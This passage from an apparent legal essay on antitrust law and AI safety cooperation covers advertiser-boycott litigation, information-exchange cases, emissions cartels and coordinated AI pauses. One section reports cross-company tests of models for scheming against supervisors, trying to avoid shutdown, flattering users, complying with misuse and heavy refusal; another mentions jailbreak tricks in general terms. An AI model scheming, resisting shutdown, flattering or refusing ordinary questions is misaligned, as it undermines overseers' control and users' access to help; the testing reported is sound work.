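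Some of the evidence is ambiguous. The trade association's vice president said that agencies had to "put competition aside" on safety, which could describe a cartel or an ordinary effort to write definitions. Other documents are harder to explain. In 2019 a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert one another to content they should blacklist. Later that year, Publicis staff planned to outdo WPP's brand-safety guide and to keep their own from the public, which suggests that the agencies did see safety as a way to compete. In 2021 GARM's leader suggested wording for the misinformation category with one website, Breitbart, in mind.

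### X's lawsuit

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, and many advertisers soon left. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost X billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM within days, and X later added more defendants.

The defendants replied that X had shown only "mere possibilities of agreement" (MLex's *Advertisers file replies in support of dismissing X Corp.'s US antitrust claims*, 2025). On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle, in Dallas, dismissed the case for a different reason. She wrote that even if X's allegations were true, it had not suffered an antitrust injury, the kind of loss from reduced competition that every private plaintiff must show (MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a competing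 social media company "corner the supply market for online advertising space" (quoted in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers*, 2026). She also found that the court lacked jurisdiction over several defendants. The same federal district court dismissed a similar suit by Rumble, a video platform, partly on jurisdictional grounds, but left Rumble free to sue again (JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*).

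X appealed. In July 2026 it settled with the federation, which promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026). The appeal continued against ten advertisers, including Mars, CVS, Shell and Lego. In August the Department of Justice sided with X (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026).

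The appeal depends on whether a group of buyers can cause a seller antitrust injury without helping the seller's rivals. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that they can. When members of an association bargain together, they directly harm whoever is on the other side, as Indiana's dentists harmed the insurers who wanted X-rays from them. He is right about where the harm falls, but the government brought that case and the others he relies on for the point, *Professional Engineers* and *Trial Lawyers*, so the Court did not have to decide whether a private plaintiff could recover damages.

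The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks the judge treated two questions as one. In its view, a court considering antitrust injury should assume that the boycott was unlawful and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the reduction in competition. X's lost sales would meet that test. Whether the boycott reduced competition at all is a separate question, and X might still lose on it.

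### The FTC's orders against the agencies

The FTC had more success, though without a trial. In June 2025 it made Omnicom accept conditions on its $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved that September, bars Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless a client expressly and individually tells it to. The order also covers views about whether news reporting is true, which the draft had not spelled out (MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order ignored the merger's more likely effects on competition.

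In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and all three settled immediately. Only one FTC commissioner voted because the other had recused himself. A federal court in Texas has since approved the three orders. Havas agreed to a similar order on 30 June. MediaPost reported that WPP settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and Havas did the same.

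The FTC's *[Proposed] Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026) would bind Havas for ten years. Havas could not agree with another agency to limit business with any publisher because of the publisher's news or political commentary. It could still use a blacklist that a client requested, but could not offer it to another client. It would also have to report how often each publisher appeared on clients' political blacklists.

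The order goes further than section 1 of the Sherman Act. Havas could not use an outside organisation's ratings of journalistic standards to decide where its clients' advertisements go, even on its own initiative, although an agency that chose such ratings independently would not be colluding. A company can accept wider limits in a settlement than a court would impose after a trial, so the orders are better evidence of the FTC's objections than of the law's limits.

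### What can be said for the advertisers

Advertisers are free to choose where to spend their money. A toy maker that stops advertising on a platform because it dislikes the content there has made an ordinary business decision, and many companies may make the same decision at once in response to the same news. The brands in X's appeal say X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

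Shared definitions also help advertisers compare what platforms offer. If a client asks to avoid violent content, the client, its agency and the platform all need to mean the same thing by "violent". The FTC accepts that brand safety matters to advertisers, and gives the example of an airline that does not want its ads beside news of a plane crash.

This defence works well for the Framework, which gave advertisers information and left the choice to them. It also covers the Floor if agencies treated it as a default that any client could change. It fails if the agencies promised one another to keep publishers below the Floor off their clients' plans, because clients would then have lost the choice the definitions were meant to inform. No court has decided whether the agencies made such a promise. Misinformation is especially ill-suited to a common rule, because advertisers disagree about what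 counts as misinformation and agencies could have competed by offering different definitions.

### AI codes that punish developers who do not sign

Suppose the largest AI developers adopt a code that requires outside testing before release and strong security for unreleased models. To enforce it, they agree not to supply, buy from or share safety information with any developer that refuses to sign. Courts would probably treat these three promises differently.

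The promise not to supply carries the most legal risk. If the members that rent out computing power control most of what an outsider could rent, they would be enforcing private rules by denying rivals something they need, as the Fashion Originators' Guild did. Sincere fear of a disaster would not be a legal defense, just as concern for safe buildings was not a defense for the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. A cloud company may still decide on its own to refuse customers it considers reckless, and may write its own security conditions into its contracts.

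A promise not to buy from outsiders matters less if the members buy only a small share, say 3 per cent, of what an outsider sells. But they may be almost the only customers for some services, such as specialised safety testing, and a testing company could close if they all refused to buy from it. An outside developer would also have an easier case than X, because AI developers would gain customers if a rival failed, whereas the advertisers gained nothing obvious from X's decline. Even Judge Boyle's reasoning might therefore leave room for the developer's claim.

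Keeping information within the group is the easiest of the three to defend. Members may reasonably want to share secrets only with companies that have promised to protect them, and a body may need to reserve some benefits for those that pay for it. The arrangement is closer to *Northwest Wholesale* as long as any developer that meets the security rules can join. It could become harder to defend if the benefit became large. Felstead suggests that developers could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller companies that cannot afford enough. If only signatories could use the pool and customers came to expect the tests it made possible, outsiders would be denied something closer to the Associated Press's news. Withholding an urgent warning about a dangerous flaw would be hard to justify as a safety measure.

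The body can use milder penalties. It can investigate a member, hear the member's side, publish a reasoned finding and withdraw the right to claim compliance with the code. Customers, insurers and cloud companies can then each decide whether to keep dealing with that member. But if the members meet after an expulsion and assure one another that they will all stop dealing with the company, they have agreed to a collective refusal to deal, even though the code itself contains no such agreement.

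## Sharing safety information and testing each other's models

Competitors can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act by sharing too much information with one another. A plaintiff can use the exchange as a "plus factor", alongside parallel conduct, as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices. The exchange can also be the violation itself. In such cases the companies have agreed only to share information, and the court examines how the sharing affects competition.

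Sharing prices does harm by helping each company predict how its rivals will respond. Suppose three companies sell cardboard boxes at $1.00 each, and one considers cutting its price to 95 cents. If its rivals take two months to notice, it can win many of their customers. If it has promised to tell them its prices whenever they ask, they can match the cut the same day, and all three will sell about as many boxes as before for less money. The company will probably keep its price at $1.00 without anyone asking it to.

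### How courts judge an exchange

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered price exchanges among eighteen manufacturers that made about 90 per cent of the corrugated containers shipped from plants in the Southeast. When one manufacturer asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the other usually answered, expecting the same in return. The Court treated this practice as an agreement, even though the exchanges were irregular and any manufacturer could stop. It ruled against the manufacturers because a company that knew a rival's price usually matched it, which kept prices within a narrow range.

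The evidence of harm was mixed. Prices had been falling, and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years because anyone could enter the business for $50,000 to $75,000. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, thought small newcomers were just as likely to undercut their rivals as to go along with them. Justice Abe Fortas, who sided with the majority, pointed to better evidence of harm. Prices sometimes fell unusually sharply when some manufacturers temporarily stopped exchanging price information.

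The Court had approved a different kind of exchange in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. v. United States* (1925). Twenty-two companies, which by the government's estimate made 70 per cent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring in 1922, reported their sales and stocks to their trade association. Its secretary sent back summaries, along with estimates of average costs. The summaries covered only completed sales, left out buyers' names, and appeared in trade journals that at least 90 per cent of buyers read. The government did not show that the members had agreed on prices, and they usually charged less than other manufacturers. Until July 1923, four months after the government sued, the summaries had also identified each mill by a number, so the Court approved a version that revealed less than the one the government had first challenged.

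The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), after plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the discounts that customers claimed to be getting elsewhere. The companies argued that they had to do this to comply with a statute against price discrimination. The Court refused to exempt them, and AI developers that discussed prices in the name of safety could expect the same result. But the Court also wrote that exchanging information can make a market more competitive, so the per se rule does not apply to the exchange itself. It said courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

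The fullest modern account of those factors is *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies that together employed 80 to 90 per cent of the industry's workforce. She alleged that they had exchanged detailed data on the pay of managers, professionals and technical staff and used it to hold salaries down, saving Exxon $20 million a year. Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. She had to assume that the allegations were true, and held that the case could proceed under the full rule of reason.

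The age of the data counted against the companies, because courts worry most about competitors sharing plans and least about past figures, and the companies' staff allegedly met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. The data were also too detailed. Although a consulting firm combined the figures, a company could obtain results for as few as three competitors, which allegedly let it check whether they had kept to their announced budgets. The employees never saw the data, so they could not use them to bargain for higher pay.

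Combining companies' figures does little to hide each company's figure when there are few companies. If two AI developers learn that they spent an average of $40 billion on computing, the one that spent $30 billion can work out that the other spent $50 billion.

Sotomayor also considered whether the market made coordination easy. Coordination is easier when there are few competitors and their products are alike, because each can tell at once whether another has stopped cooperating. The trial judge thought jobs at different oil companies were too varied to compare. Sotomayor replied that the companies had made them comparable by matching each job to a similar one at Chevron and adjusting for the differences.

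Shared safety tests could do the same for AI models. If the developers publish the scores, buyers can compare models and competition improves. But if only the developers see the scores, each learns how far ahead or behind it is, and the leader learns how long it can delay improving its product without losing its lead.

### The meat processors' reports

The government recently applied these ideas to Agri Stats, a company that collected prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back to the processors in detailed reports. Restaurants and grocery stores could not get this information. The Justice Department alleged that the reports helped processors raise prices and coordinate how much meat to produce. The department sued in September 2023, and the trial was due in May 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over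 Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

The two sides instead filed a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026, subject to the court's approval. Agri Stats would have to stop issuing sales reports and private pricing information, and stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants. It would have to offer most of its remaining information to American meat buyers as well, and accept limits on how recent the data could be. A subsidiary could keep selling its price reports, which are less detailed and already available to buyers.

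These terms closely follow the factors in *Todd*, but they come from a settlement, so no court decided whether the original reports were unlawful. They still matter to other industries. The law firm WilmerHale, in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), notes that federal agencies have rarely challenged an information exchange for its own effects, and expects the settlement to indicate how their future guidance will treat exchanges.

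Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Department's antitrust division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors that they consider too sensitive for everyone else. This test works well for prices but badly for security flaws, because a developer has an honest reason to tell only its rivals about a flaw. Their models may have the same weakness, and publishing it would help attackers.

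### Special treatment for cyber threats

American enforcers have already accepted that reasoning for cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This information is usually technical, such as the distinctive code in malicious software or the internet address from which an attack came. A rival can learn little from it about prices, output or business plans. The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason, and cited a 2000 business review letter in which the Department had cleared a similar exchange among energy companies.

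The statement describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law, so it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It also refers to general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024.

Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which says that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The protection does not cover price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans.

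Some AI safety information fits the Act easily. For example, a method of breaking into the servers that store a model is a threat to a computer system in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the Act covers a trick that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because the trick defeats one of the model's safeguards but endangers people outside the computer system. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but he recommends an express exemption. Members of Congress have proposed bills on sharing AI threat information.

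Since 2025, Congress has renewed the 2015 Act only for short periods. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, leaving companies without its protection for six weeks, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. A law signed on 3 February renewed it until 30 September and retroactively covered the earlier gap, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. In October, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, would accept a long-term renewal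 only if it included a provision on speech.

If the Act lapses again, sharing technical warnings will probably still be lawful under the rule of reason. But a company's lawyers will have less to rely on when an engineer asks whether to send an urgent warning, and they cannot count on Congress to restore the Act's protection retroactively.

### What AI developers share

Frontier Model Forum members have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very few details of how the arrangement works. Information about threats and vulnerabilities closely resembles what the agencies discussed in 2014. Information about capability advances is more sensitive, because a company that warns that its new model can design a pathogen also reveals to competitors how good the model is at biology.

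OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed against the people supervising them. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse, and trying to avoid being shut down. Each company switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could run its tests.

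The two companies published their results that August. In OpenAI's test for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to comply with simulated misuse.

This exercise carried little antitrust risk. Customers could already use all the models, so the tests revealed no plans. Anyone choosing between the models could read the results. The companies also had not promised to change or delay any product.

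Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because a developer could fix problems before release. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models "potentially" because they feared that regulators would scrutinize work on unreleased ones more closely. This is his inference, and he cites neither company for it. A simpler explanation is that an unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and few companies would give one to their closest competitor even if antitrust law did not exist.

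### Whether fear of the law has stopped cooperation

The evidence that antitrust law has stopped AI developers from cooperating on safety is weak. The strongest is Anthropic's 2024 submission, which asked regulators for guidance on what coordination the law permits. The request is good evidence that the company was uncertain about the law, but a company can be uncertain and cooperate anyway. Felstead also quotes the agencies' former guidelines, which accepted that companies might avoid useful collaborations if they thought antitrust law was hostile to such work. That was a general remark about business, written long before frontier AI developers existed. He does not identify an AI safety project that a company dropped because of legal advice.

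Developers have meanwhile cooperated a good deal under existing law, through the Forum's sharing agreement, the joint tests and the planned standards body.

A dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI shows more directly how closely each company guards its technology against the other. In August 2025, the same month the joint results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. The dispute did not end cooperation, as Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

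On the other hand, there would be little public evidence of companies' fear of antitrust liability even if it were common. Lawyers' advice is confidential, and companies seldom announce projects they decided not to start. The prospect of treble damages could also lead a careful lawyer to advise against a project that would probably survive in court. A draft agreement that lawyers had cut back, or a drop in sharing while the 2015 Act was out of force, would be much better evidence than a general call for clarity. Antitrust might not be the cause of such a drop, though, because the Act also protects companies from other lawsuits and from public-records requests.

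Fear of antitrust law plausibly explains some of the developers' caution, especially about unreleased models, but the evidence so far does not show that it has been decisive. An exemption might therefore produce less new cooperation than its supporters hope.

### Which information is risky to share

The factors from the court cases suggest a rough ranking, by antitrust risk, of the information AI developers might share with one another. In every example, the market is concentrated and the information goes to competitors privately.

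| Information | Risk | Reason | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method of attacking AI models | Low | It helps rivals fix a weakness and reveals little about the sender's plans | Higher if the warning names customers or describes an unreleased product |
| A safety test result on an unreleased model | Medium | It may show how capable the model is and how close it is to release | Lower if it goes only to safety staff and covers only the danger in question |
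| A training schedule | High | It helps rivals predict when the next model will arrive, and how hard they need to work until then | Lower once the training is over and the model is public |
| A planned release date | High | Rivals can time their own releases around it | Much lower after a public announcement |
| A future price | High | Rivals can match it before customers have a chance to compare offers | Much lower once the price is public |

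Future prices are the riskiest item in the table to share, because they have the least to do with safety and are what courts have dealt with most. Training schedules and release dates are harder to keep out of a conversation about safety. But if a developer discovers that its next model, due in May, can be tricked into writing malicious software, it can describe the trick and the fix to its rivals without revealing the release date or the model's other capabilities.

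Test results are the hardest safety information to handle, because a serious warning may be useless unless it describes what the model did. Sharing that much detail for a good reason would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. The legal position changes if the developers that receive the warning reply that they will hold back their own models too, because they may then have an agreement about output.

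## Agreements to limit or slow technical development

Two developers that agree to hold back their next models have agreed to restrict output, whether or not they discuss price. If customers have to wait an extra year for a better product, they are worse off for that year even if the old product costs the same.

Competition speeds up development because each company fears that another will launch first. Suppose two companies could each launch a better heart monitor in January by spending an extra $20 million, or in July without the extra spending. A company that launched alone in January would take $50 million in profit from the other. Each therefore spends the $20 million, both launch in January, and neither takes profit from the other. If they agreed to wait until July, each would save $20 million, and patients would go six months without the better monitor.

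AI developers describe their own race in similar terms. Felstead quotes a paper in which the philosopher Amanda Askell and others say that developers racing to the bottom on safety would all be better off cooperating, although each believes it would gain by defecting. Members of a price cartel have the same problem, since they all profit from high prices but each is tempted to undercut the rest. But a pause in AI might protect the public from a disaster, whereas the makers of heart monitors would only save themselves money. After *Professional Engineers*, an American court would find it hard to give that difference much weight.

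Some joint limits on technology are lawful. Every standard excludes some options, and partners in a research project have to choose which ideas to pursue. Many useful examples come from the car industry, where enforcers have accused manufacturers of agreeing to reduce their vehicles' pollution by too little or too much.

### The smog case

In the early 1950s, researchers found that cars were a main cause of smog. American carmakers responded in 1955 by agreeing to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. According to Judge Manuel Real in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they also agreed not to publish their data on a device, or offer the device to the public, unless all of them consented.

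The Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. The suit alleged that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from other companies (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, C.D. Cal. 1970).

One of the devices, which cost buyers only $5 to $10, fed unburned petrol from the crankcase (the housing around the crankshaft) back into the engine instead of letting it escape. All cars had it from the 1963 models onwards. According to TIME's *Autos*, the Department alleged that manufacturers could have fitted it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The Department also alleged that executives had falsely claimed it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that manufacturers had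 fitted them only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

A manufacturer acting alone might have gained little from fitting a device early, since most of the benefit went to people who had not bought the car. But doing so would have shown regulators that the other manufacturers could fit one too. An agreement to wait would have protected all of them from regulatory pressure.

The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. States and cities had wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim treble damages, but the companies refused to settle on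 those terms.

The 1969 decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with an order by Judge Jesse Curtis (1982) in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later relaxed those rules in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), but it still prohibited the companies from conspiring to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls. They could not agree to delay a device or otherwise "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". They also had to license their older patents on these devices royalty-free to anyone who asked. The judgment allowed lawful joint research and expired after five years.

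Because the companies settled, no court decided whether they had broken the law. But the terms show that the Department was willing to let manufacturers develop a device together, as long as each decided for itself when to install it.

Antitrust law did not help the people who breathed the smog. In 34 further cases, most brought by states and cities, plaintiffs asked Judge Real to make the manufacturers fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. An appeals court had already rejected their claims for damages. Real assumed that the companies had agreed to some delay but still dismissed the cases. He reasoned that the smog came from cars the companies had sold in competition with one another, and that an antitrust court could only order remedies that restored competition. American antitrust law gives little weight to outsiders' safety when competitors offer it as a defence, and in these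 cases harm to outsiders did not entitle them to a remedy either.

### The European emissions cartel

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars remove them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, and drivers dislike both.

Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue they expected an average car to use, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). Together, tank size and range limited how much AdBlue a car could use, and therefore how well it could clean its exhaust. If every car has a 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres,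 no car can use more than a litre per 1,000 kilometres on average. A manufacturer that wanted to use twice as much would have to break the agreement on tank size or on range.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* describes this as the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit on technical development, without any price fixing, market sharing or output restriction. The Commission treated the agreement as harmful by its nature, under a European legal test that differs from the American ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that it therefore did not help the companies to claim they had never carried out the agreement.

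The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It would otherwise have been fined about €727 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission took 20 per cent off every fine because its legal theory was new, and another 10 per cent because the companies settled and admitted taking part. It had also investigated their work on particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that part of the case for lack of evidence. BMW emphasised that the Commission had abandoned most of its charges, according to Autocar Professional's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*.

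On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about other joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further, and explained why for each item. Some of the work left every manufacturer free to do better. The companies had built a shared software platform for controlling the dose of AdBlue, but each supplied its own data for each model. They had set minimum quality requirements for parts, but any of them could demand more. They had also focused their joint research on liquid systems, while remaining free to develop and sell other technologies on their own.

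Other joint decisions made things easier for drivers without affecting how well the cars cleaned their exhaust. A standard filler neck meant that any AdBlue bottle or pump would fit any car. The companies had discussed how a car should warn its driver to refill the tank. The department doubted that anyone would choose a car for its warning light, and thought a common system could help people who changed cars. The companies could share estimates of demand to plan a network of refill points if they combined the figures and removed names. They could also prepare a common position on future laws if they did not use those discussions to coordinate what they sold.

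The tank agreement failed on both counts. It stopped each company from offering something better, and it concerned features customers care about, namely how clean a car is and how often they have to refill the tank.

### Agreements to be cleaner than required

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a voluntary framework with the California Air Resources Board to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by about 3.7 per cent a year from model year 2022 to 2026. At the time, the federal government was planning to freeze its own standards at the 2020 level.

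Within weeks, the Department of Justice opened an inquiry into whether the four companies had agreed with one another, rather than each dealing only with California. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. In June, John Elias, an official in the Department's antitrust division, told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. In August 2020, the four companies and Volvo completed separate agreements with California.

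Truck makers took a greater risk by signing a single document. Daimler Truck, International Motors, PACCAR and Volvo sell about 99 per cent of heavy trucks in the United States. In July 2023 they joined California's regulator in the Clean Truck Partnership and agreed to follow the state's rules on selling more zero-emission trucks and cutting emissions from diesel ones. In return, the regulator modified some requirements. It also promised reasonable notice of new ones and help with charging infrastructure, according to ESG Today.

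The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) raises three objections. First, all four rivals had signed the same agreement, so any of them might try to enforce its limits against another. Second, the companies had promised to meet the rules even if a court decided that California had no authority to impose them, a term that FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". Third, California's voters had no obvious way to change the terms through their elected officials.

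The second objection is the strongest. When the companies signed, they expected to have to obey these rules anyway, and the partnership made some of them easier to meet, so it is hard to see how it reduced output at that point. But in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that removed the federal permission the rules depended on. If the promise survived, four competitors had agreed to sell fewer diesel trucks even though no valid regulation required it. The FTC took no position on whether the promise had taken effect.

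The FTC closed its investigation in August 2025, after the companies stated in writing that the partnership was unenforceable and that each would sell trucks regardless of its limits. They also promised not to sign another state agreement that fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it against one another, or that outlasts the state's authority. The FTC did not decide whether they had broken the law. In the same week, the companies sued California's regulator, saying it had put them in an "impossible position", and settled a case that Nebraska and other states had brought over the partnership, according to FreightWaves' *Clean Truck Partnership takes another blow with FTC deal*.

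FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was blunter than the agency's joint statement. In his *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that environmental and social goals "can never justify unlawful collusion" and that he doubted most companies citing such goals were sincere. He pointed out that a large battery-powered truck costs about $400,000, compared with $180,000 for a diesel one.

| Case | What the agreement limited | What buyers stood to lose | Outcome |
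|---|---|---|---|
| American car makers, 1969 | When each company installed pollution controls (alleged) | Cleaner cars, sooner | Consent decree without an admission |
| Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, 2021 | Tank size and refill range, and so how well cars could clean their exhaust | Cleaner cars, or fewer refills | €875 million in fines |
| Four car makers and California, 2019–2020 | Emissions from new cars | Cheaper or more powerful cars with higher emissions | Inquiry closed without action |
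| Clean Truck Partnership, 2025 | Sales of diesel trucks, and their emissions | Cheaper diesel trucks | Inquiry closed after written promises |

In the first two cases the agreements allegedly made the air dirtier, and in the last two they would have made it cleaner. American enforcers investigated both kinds, so a good purpose does not protect companies from an inquiry. The companies' market share affected the likely harm more than their purpose did. The four car makers sold only about 30 per cent of new cars in the United States, so a buyer who disliked the deal could easily choose another maker, while a buyer of heavy trucks could not. The leading AI developers are closer to the truck makers' position if customers see no good substitute for their best models.

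### Three ways to arrange a pause

The most developed plan for a coordinated pause in AI is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead summarises it, the plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
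3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they have met set safety thresholds.

The third step creates most of the legal difficulty, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. The ban on publishing research is also risky. The car makers' 1955 agreement had a similar rule about data on pollution controls, and the government sued them over their cooperation under it. AI developers would have a better reason for secrecy if the research explained how to build something dangerous, but they would need to limit the ban to that research.

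Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to put the plan into practice, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. **Voluntary pausing** carries the least risk because it involves no agreement. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public, and makes no promise to its rivals.

Voluntary pausing is also the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. A company that stops alone can fall behind quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling about every four months. If that continued, by the end of a developer's year-long pause, its rivals' models could handle tasks about eight times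 as long as when the pause began.

A voluntary promise can also turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and under the charter the details would be worked out in "case-by-case agreements". If the two companies then arranged for OpenAI to withdraw its products, a court could treat that as an output restriction.

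**A common auditor** with a separate contract for each developer carries more risk. Felstead thinks independent tests that leave no room for discretion might help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He also suggests that the auditor might qualify as a standards body, since a federal statute guarantees such bodies the rule of reason when they develop standards.

A formal agreement carries the most risk. The developers negotiate a contract, hire someone to run the tests, and promise to report failures and stop work when any of them fails. This is a direct promise between competitors to develop and supply less, so a court might condemn it under the per se rule without hearing the safety argument.

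Felstead's ranking is sensible, but the gap between the last two designs may be small. Developers would make almost the same commitments in both, and courts look at what an arrangement does rather than how many documents it uses. Separate contracts helped the car makers in California present their promises as individual ones because no company's duties depended on another's results. Under the common auditor, each developer's duties would depend on other developers' results.

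Alaga and Schuett's remaining option is a law requiring the pause. Developers that stopped work to comply with it would not be colluding, but they should not also promise one another to keep pausing if a court struck the law down. That promise would have the same flaw as the truck makers' Dead Hand Provision.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

A pause needs commitment, notice, verification and penalties, and Felstead argues that each of these would help a plaintiff. Commitment turns several similar decisions into an agreement. Notices of failed tests would give the plaintiff a dated record of who told whom to stop. Inspectors' reports would show that each company had checked whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which a company acting independently has much less reason to do. A penalty for leaving early would show that the companies considered themselves bound.

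In a 2026 essay on a possible pause, Anthropic's institute wrote that developers would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. If those terms were written down, a plaintiff would have little difficulty proving what the companies had agreed to.

Developers could try to avoid this by keeping the arrangement vague, but they would then lose much of its value. If no one can check whether a rival has stopped, each company has a reason to continue in secret. Hiding a detailed agreement would be worse, since a jury would probably take the secrecy as a sign of guilt.

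Felstead is right about the evidence, but proof of an agreement is a problem only if the agreement is unlawful. The songwriters in *Broadcast Music* never hid their blanket licence, and it survived. A written agreement to pause would at least let its defenders point to a narrow trigger, a short time limit and an independent judge. Those details might help under the rule of reason but would count for little under the per se rule, so developers have to worry more about which test the court chooses than about how much evidence they leave. No court has yet ruled on any of these designs, although *Buist v. Anthropic* concerns an alleged agreement to slow down.

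### Would a standard that leaves timing alone escape?

Developers might instead agree on safety conditions without setting dates. For example, they might agree not to release any model with advanced biological skills until its safeguards have withstood 30 days of attacks by outside experts. Each developer would still decide when to train its models, when to submit them for testing, and when to release those that pass.

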